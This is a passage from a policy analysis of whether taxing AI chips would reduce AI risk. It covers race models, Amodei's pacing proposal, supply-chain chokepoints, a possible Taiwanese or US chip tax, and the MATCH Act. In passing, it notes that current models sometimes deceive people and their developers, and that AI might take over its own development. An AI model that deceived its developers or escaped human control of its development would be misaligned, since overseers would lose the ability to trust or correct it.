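A tax could increase the danger even if China doesn't take the lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster.

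When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses this safety level, up to a maximum of 1:

leader's safety = lead / e

Suppose the lead is 0.4 and e is 0.8, so the leader's safety is 0.5. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1, for an expected payoff of about 0.1. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.2, also 0.1, so it has no reason to take the extra risk. If the leader were more careful and therefore slower, the second team would gain by racing past it.

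| Lead | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

If a tax on the leader alone halved its lead, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%, even though the leader still won. If the two sides then halved their enmity, the chance would return to 50%. A tax on the follower alone would make the leader safer, and US export controls work roughly like such a tax.

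The model leaves out the main reason for slowing down, which is to gain time. Its teams choose their safety levels once and learn nothing while they wait, so a delay can't help them. In reality a laboratory that finished two months later might have learned something about controlling its system. The model's lead is also on the same scale as safety, so the US lead, which is measured in months, can't be entered into the formula.

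The same paper implies that inspections under an agreement could increase the risk of disaster. In its model, two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own, and a 67% chance if both teams know both capabilities. Inspectors who revealed that China was close behind could therefore make US laboratories less careful if the agreement later collapsed. But a 2022 working paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in very fierce races that a careless competitor is almost sure to win.

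Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* adds what a chip tax changes, the price of compute. Players buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

For each player, A and B measure productivity, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance, respectively, respond to more compute. The number θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A player's chance of winning is its share of the players' total performance, and "safety" is the odds that the player doesn't cause a disaster.

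If a higher price leads every player to cut both kinds of compute to a fraction c of the former amount, the odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and a 20% cut (c = 0.8), performance falls by about 11%. If θ is 2, the odds rise by about 12%, because weaker systems are easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, they fall by about 5%, because the loss of safety research matters more. The odds stay the same when θ equals α/β, which here is 1.

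In both cases the players use less compute for safety. The higher price makes AI safer only when it holds back performance enough to compensate. Nobody knows the real value of θ, and it may differ between, for example, preventing misuse and preventing a system from deceiving its developers. The paper also tests its claims by computer on many sets of numbers instead of proving them.

Taxing only one player is harder to judge. In one of the paper's cases, one player is twice as productive as the other, and a government can offer either of them compute at half price. When θ is very high, the world is safest if neither player gets the discount. When θ is only moderately high, it is safest if the more productive player alone gets it. Taking that discount away would double the player's price, just as a 100% tax would, so such a tax would make the world safer when θ is very high and more dangerous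 when θ is only moderately high.

Compute already costs US developers less than Chinese developers, because export controls and smugglers' margins raise its price in China. A US chip tax would remove part of that advantage. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, warns that a small advantage can be especially dangerous, since the weaker player may give up safety to catch up. It concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. Jensen prefers taxes or subsidies that depend on what developers do, such as a discount for passing a safety audit.

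### Spending part of the lead on safety

A country that is ahead can use some of its lead to make its AI safer and still finish first. Amodei's case for pacing is largely that it should do this. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Today's models can act on their own and sometimes deceive people, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

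Amodei does not want companies to stop training models, and he attaches several conditions to slowing down. Outside evaluators would work inside each laboratory, with employee-level access, to check that it kept its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and speed, with government help where competition law might otherwise prevent it. The United States and its allies would then try to reach an agreement with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he would not let China overtake, and that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts that the US lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves.

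Even if half of any US delay also reached China, the US lead would only just cover a one-year delay. It would not cover a two-year delay unless the United States first increased its lead or China agreed to slow down as well.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. (Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and he competes with the companies that such a law would restrict, so his judgement of the right pace is not disinterested.)

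A chip tax would encourage laboratories to buy fewer chips, but not to use the extra time for safety. A laboratory short of compute might even cut safety research first. Congress could reduce the tax for laboratories that passed an outside audit, or refund it on chips used for safety research. The refund would be hard to administer because safety and capability research can look very similar, and the same experiment may serve both.

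Laboratories can also improve safety without giving up any of their lead, by taking compute from customers. Gan models a regulator that won't let any capability arrive more than 12 months late, a limit that represents the risk that a rival might overtake. In his main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. Customers lose services equal to about two months of the average supply. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. The percentages come from assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, but if he is even roughly right, a requirement to spend more on safety would be less vulnerable to the race argument than a tax.

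### When the argument succeeds

If a tax cut US compute by 20% while export controls stayed in force, China probably would not overtake the United States. The United States would still be about five months ahead, even if the tax did not slow China at all. Opponents would have to argue instead that laboratories cut more corners with a five-month lead than with a seven-month lead, and that this does more harm than the extra time does good. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives them a reason to think so, but no estimate of the size of the effect.

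The race argument is much stronger against a tax that halves US compute. It would succeed if US laboratories couldn't move their training abroad, China didn't slow down or depend much on US systems, and a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster. It would be stronger still if the government relaxed its export controls at the same time. If China were delayed half as much as the United States, the US lead would be about three and a half months, which leaves little room for error in either the tax or the estimates. Anyone proposing a tax this heavy would need a commitment from China that inspectors could check, or good evidence that Chinese developers can't make progress without US models to learn from.

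## Whether control of the supply chain can make one country's tax global

When a country taxes its own AI developers, a rival can overtake it only by using chips that aren't subject to the tax. But chipmakers everywhere depend on a few suppliers. A government with authority over one of those suppliers might be able to tax AI developers in every country, whether or not their own governments agree.

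### Five chokepoints

Belfield (2024) finds in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each item on the control list of the main nuclear exporters has between six and 59 manufacturers. A step with only one to three companies can be a chokepoint, but only if the target country can't supply itself. The test for this in a draft amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) is whether any "country of concern" makes comparable tools in high volume.

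| Step | Market share | Who could tax it | AI chips that would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML makes all EUV machines and most DUV machines | Netherlands | Those from machines already installed |
| Chip design | US companies design about 97% of new AI compute | United States | Huawei's and other Chinese designs |
| Leading-edge foundry work | TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip | Taiwan | Those from SMIC, Samsung, Intel and TSMC's US factories |
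| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix has over half, and Samsung and Micron nearly all the rest | South Korea, United States | Those with other kinds of memory or Chinese HBM |
| Materials and tools | Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of the machines that coat wafers for printing, and Ajinomoto nearly all of one insulating film | Japan | Those from existing machines and stocks |

(EUV machines print the finest circuits, using extreme-ultraviolet light, and DUV machines use deep-ultraviolet light. The 97% is what remains after subtracting Chinese-made chips. The memory and Japanese figures are approximate industry counts from 2025.)

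A government that controls an essential but cheap input can affect AI development more by banning exports of the input than by taxing them. If Japan stopped exporting Ajinomoto's film, most production of advanced chips would halt once stocks ran out. If Japan taxed the film at 25%, AI developers would hardly notice, because the film is a tiny part of a chip's cost.

A Dutch tax has the same weakness. ASML's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so a 25% tax on all of it would have raised about €8 billion. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, which would be worth $236 billion at $40,000 each. If the buyers of those chips paid the whole tax, their costs would rise by only about 4%, and the increase would be smaller in practice because makers of phone and memory chips would pay part of it. The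 tax also wouldn't apply to machines already installed, so it would take years to affect much of the world's chip output. The Netherlands couldn't introduce an export duty by itself anyway, because the European Union sets customs duties for all its members.

Memory is a larger part of a chip's cost. If it accounts for $5,000 of a $40,000 chip, a 25% South Korean tax on it would come to $1,250, or about 3% of the chip's price. Micron, a US company, could offer untaxed memory, but it couldn't quickly replace SK Hynix and Samsung. Chip designers could also use less high-bandwidth memory. Cerebras already makes an AI chip without any.

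### If Taiwan alone taxed AI chips

Suppose Taiwan charges 25% on every AI chip that leaves its foundries, wherever the buyer is. Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 with a gross margin of 75%, so the chip costs $10,000 to make. Assume $5,000 of this goes to memory makers, $4,000 to TSMC for the processor and packaging, and $1,000 to other suppliers. This split is a guess, but TSMC's invoice must be well below $10,000.

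The table shows the effect if Nvidia passes the whole tax on, buyers keep their budgets fixed and compute grows 3.3-fold a year.

| What Taiwan taxes at 25% | Tax per chip | Increase in price | Delay for buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's selling price, $40,000 | $10,000 | 25% | 2.2 months |
| Production cost, $10,000 | $2,500 | 6.25% | 18 days |
| TSMC's invoice, $4,000 | $1,000 | 2.5% | 8 days |

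The easiest price to tax when a chip leaves the foundry is the one TSMC charges. If TSMC charges $4,000 for a chip that Nvidia sells for $40,000, Taiwan would have to tax TSMC's invoice at 250% to collect as much as a 25% tax on Nvidia's price. A fixed charge of $10,000 per chip, or a charge per H100-equivalent, would avoid this problem. An advantage of taxing the invoice is that companies that design their own chips can't escape the tax by avoiding Nvidia's margin. If TSMC also charges $4,000 for a TPU that costs Google $12,000, a 25% invoice tax would add $1,000, or about 8%, to Google's cost.

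Nvidia probably couldn't pass the whole of a Taiwanese tax on to buyers while chips are scarce. Under a US import duty, it could offer chips to untaxed buyers abroad, but a Taiwanese tax would apply to nearly all its buyers. Its suppliers can't make more chips, and if Nvidia already charges the highest price at which it can sell them all, raising the price would leave some unsold. It would do better to pay the tax out of its $30,000 margin, in which case the tax wouldn't slow AI development anywhere.

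Taiwan would still raise $5.9 billion a year from a tax of $1,000 on each of 5.9 million Nvidia chips. A tax of $10,000 each would raise $59 billion, more than half of what Taiwan's central government spends.

If suppliers have spare capacity, Nvidia might raise its price and sell fewer chips. A company that sets its own price finds a 75% margin most profitable when a 1% increase would lose it about 1.33% of its sales. How much of a tax it passes on depends on how buyers respond to larger increases. With a $1,000 tax on TSMC's invoice, there are two simple cases:

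- If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, Nvidia adds $500 to the price and sells just under 2% fewer chips. The delay is about five days.
- If each 1% increase always loses Nvidia the same percentage of its sales, it adds $4,000 to the price and sells 12% fewer chips. The delay is about 1.3 months.

A 25% tax on Nvidia's selling price would then slow buyers as much as a 25% tax on the full production cost. Nvidia would keep 80 cents of each dollar buyers pay, so a $10,000 production cost would affect its pricing as much as a $12,500 cost would without the tax. Either tax would cut sales by 4% in the straight-line case and by 26% in the other, delaying buyers by about two weeks and three months respectively. The tax on the selling price would take more of Nvidia's profit.

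Taiwan could therefore slow AI more reliably by capping chip exports than by taxing them. If it sold export permits for only 80% of the chips its foundries could make, 20% fewer would leave Taiwan, regardless of how Nvidia set its prices. A cap would be harder to defend under world trade rules, which generally allow export taxes but ban export quotas, with exceptions such as national security.

Buyers in every country would pay whatever part of the tax Nvidia passed on, unless they bought Chinese-made chips. US buyers would pay most of it, since they buy most of the world's AI chips.

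### Moving production out of Taiwan

TSMC could avoid the tax by making more chips at its factory in Arizona, which began mass production in late 2024. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. On a $4,000 invoice, the difference would be $200 to $800, which is less than the $1,000 tax. Even the smallest version of the Taiwanese tax could therefore make Arizona the cheaper place to make chips.

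But Arizona doesn't have room for all that production, and a new US chip factory takes more than three years to build on average. In 2025, TSMC expected Arizona to eventually provide about 30% of its most advanced capacity, and it was flying wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for advanced packaging. The tax might also apply to those finished chips when they leave Taiwan, depending on how Taiwan's legislature worded it.

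Samsung and Intel could make AI chips as well. Samsung agreed in 2025 to make Tesla's next AI chips in Texas, under a contract worth $16.5 billion. To switch, Nvidia would have to redesign its chips for another company's manufacturing process, which usually takes more than a year, and then find enough capacity. Avoiding a $1,000 tax on a chip that earns Nvidia $30,000 would hardly justify the risk of a delay, but avoiding a $10,000 tax might.

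President Trump predicted that the United States would "have almost 50 percent of the chip manufacturing business" by the end of his term in January 2029 (Neenan 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). That is very optimistic, since the country fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. If he were right about AI chips, a Taiwanese tax would miss almost half of them, but Congress could tax those at the US factories that make them.

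### The US power over foreign-made chips

Since 1959, the US foreign direct product rule has applied US export controls to some goods made and sold entirely outside the country. A good can fall under the rule if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant with a major component that is itself a product of such technology. Both tests are in a single section of the export regulations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

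The US foreign direct product rule could cover almost every AI chip, because advanced chip factories everywhere use US machines and chip designers rely on US software. In 2020, the Commerce Department extended the rule to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with US tools. This led TSMC, the world's leading foundry, to stop taking orders from Huawei, a major customer, although neither company is American and the chips never entered the United States.

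The rule works only on companies that need something from the United States. TSMC needs US machines, spare parts and customers, but SMIC has already lost much of its access to them and still makes Huawei's chips. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export rules. The warning may have deterred some foreign buyers, but Huawei already has more demand in China than it can meet.

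### Whether a licence can carry a price

A government that can require a licence to sell seems able to tax the sale too, because it can refuse the licence until the seller pays. The H200 arrangement came close to this. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes it as permission to sell in exchange for payment.

However, the administration chose to collect the payment as an import duty rather than a licence fee. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind US chip controls, forbids fees for submitting or processing licence applications. In 1976, the Supreme Court let the president charge licence fees on imported oil, but under Section 232, which covers only imports. The Court's February 2026 tariff ruling also makes it risky for a president to claim that a power to regulate includes a power to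 tax.

Congress could remove the problem by requiring a licence for every advanced AI chip covered by the foreign direct product rule and charging 25% of the chip's price for the licence. A European designer that had TSMC make chips for German buyers would then have to pay the US Treasury. TSMC would enforce this by refusing to ship chips without a licence, since it would otherwise risk losing the US machines and parts it depends on. Chips made in the US would need a tax on manufacture instead, because the Constitution bans export taxes.

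This would require licences worldwide, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done had the government not rescinded it. It would also be hard to challenge legally. In *Out of Control*, Teter (2026) finds limited options for legal relief from the foreign direct product rule. Teter also discusses the drawbacks of expanding the rule, including retaliatory export controls, harm to the US economy and lost US credibility.

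### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a bill that would use the same rule to extend US policy through its allies. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act concerns the machines that make chips. Lawmakers from both parties introduced it in April 2026, and it has passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

The bill would ban sales of certain DUV machines to anyone in China. As Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains, it also names Chinese companies, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei, whose factories could get neither equipment nor servicing without a licence that the government would normally refuse. US toolmakers already may not service machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

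Under the US bill, allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, with a possible extension of 90 more (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict the foreign equipment. The US could follow the same pattern with a chip tax, first asking Taiwan and South Korea to match it and then collecting it through US licences if they refused.

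In early December 2026, the bill was not yet law. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, Congress would probably decide within weeks. The office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, told Zhang's newspaper that it expected the bill to be included. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that negotiations on the defence bill were nearly finished and that party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill.

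The restriction on servicing would probably matter more than the one on sales. IO+ reports that CXMT and the memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that Chinese factories would start to produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. Hindustan Times reports that only about 40% of the advanced chips Chinese factories make with these older machines are usable, compared with the usual 80%. A further drop would reduce the supply of chips that no US or Taiwanese tax can reach.

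The bill would also make controls a more reliable complement to a chip tax. ChinaTalk notes that no future administration could withdraw them by itself, so a president couldn't trade them away while the tax remained in force.

### Pressure from allies and rivals

The Dutch government has objected strongly to the MATCH Act. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," where ASML has its headquarters. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Dutch MPs warned Congress the act could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect, and that Prime Minister Rob Jetten was seeking European support. ASML's finance chief estimates that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15%.

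A tax would cost ASML much less than a ban, but the Dutch objection is partly about who decides. A US fee on chips shipped from Taiwan to Germany would raise the same objection in more countries. Allies also have reason to doubt that Washington would use the power only for safety. The law firm Miller & Chevalier observes that from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, the United States increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool rather than mainly for national security.

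Taiwan is in a weaker position to impose its own tax, because it depends on US weapons and support to deter a Chinese invasion. It also depends on the US market for many of its exports, and a tax on AI chips would fall mostly on US companies. Taiwan does have leverage, since those companies can't get enough chips elsewhere for at least two or three years. But its government might need US military help, so it is unlikely to use that leverage fully.

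Canada's experience suggests how a dispute might end. It had introduced a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and most of the companies that would have paid were American. On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped it two days later. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing AI tokens where people use them, and list a veto by the AI superpowers among the main objections to their proposal. A token tax would at least apply to customers in the country that imposes it, whereas a Taiwanese chip tax would make developers in Texas pay tax on the chips they use for their own research.

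China would have less reason to retaliate against such a tax, because the tax would slow US developers more than Chinese ones. It would have much more reason if the tax came with new limits on chipmaking equipment. In October 2025, China announced controls on foreign goods containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths by value, a rule similar in reach to the US one. Within weeks, it agreed to suspend the controls for a year as part of a truce with the United States. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in chipmaking machines, cars and weapons, so it could restrict their export to hurt a country that taxed or restricted chips.

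Companies can also respond to a chokepoint by designing around it. After the United States tightened controls on satellite parts in 1999, European manufacturers began selling satellites without US components. Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein, cited in Hindustan Times. A moderate tax gives companies less reason to do this than a ban, because paying an extra 6% is cheaper than rebuilding a supply chain. A tax heavy enough to slow AI substantially would give them more reason than a moderate one.

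### A club of chip-producing states

If the main producers acted together, none of them could gain business by staying out of the tax. Belfield proposes such a club for safety rules, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The members would begin with a registry that gave every chip a unique identity. They would then track who held each chip, carry out random audits and eventually add security features to the chips.

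A club could use the same registry to collect a tax, though Belfield doesn't propose one. Members might charge $10,000 per chip and refuse to supply any country that helped its companies avoid paying. They could share the revenue to give Taiwan and South Korea a reason to keep the tax when their factories lost orders.

Without a club, separate taxes could add up. An AI chip needs a design, a processor and memory, so buyers can't avoid a South Korean tax by paying a Taiwanese one instead. If the United States, Taiwan and South Korea each added 10% to the price, buyers would pay about 33% more, even though no government had chosen that rate. Countries in a club could agree on the total rate.

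Critics argue that denying chips to countries outside the club would lead those countries to buy from China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made this argument against the Diffusion Rule in 2025, warning that countries facing US limits would look elsewhere for AI infrastructure. Microsoft sells that infrastructure, so it had a commercial interest in opposing the rule. The danger is small for now because Huawei has few chips to spare, but it would grow if Chinese production did. Countries outside the club might also object that a few rich states were deciding who could build AI, much as states without nuclear weapons have long complained about the treaty Belfield takes as his model.

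Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of advanced chips, for example because algorithms improved or training could be spread across many sites. The existing clubs are also poor models for making decisions quickly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on goods with military uses, works by consensus, and Russia is a member. A chip club would need fewer members, and they would have to trust one another not to quietly exempt their own companies.

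### The nearest thing to a global tax

A US tax on chip designers' worldwide sales would come closest to a global tax, especially if Congress used licences to cover foreign designers too. It would apply to about 97% of new AI compute in 2026. A Taiwanese tax could cover almost as much, but US pressure might end it within weeks. Even if Taiwan kept the tax, it would cover a smaller share as new factories opened elsewhere, probably from the third year. The US tax would avoid this problem because it would apply to Nvidia's chips wherever they were made.

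As with a Taiwanese tax, Nvidia might absorb most of a U.S. tax during a shortage, so Congress would have to set the tax very high or limit the number of chips to be sure of slowing anyone.

The US tax would cover a smaller share of the world's new AI compute only as China's own production grew. Even if Huawei's production in 2030 reached the top of Epoch AI's optimistic range, other Chinese companies made a quarter as much as Huawei, and Nvidia made no more than Epoch projects for 2028, the tax would still cover more than four-fifths of the world's new AI compute.
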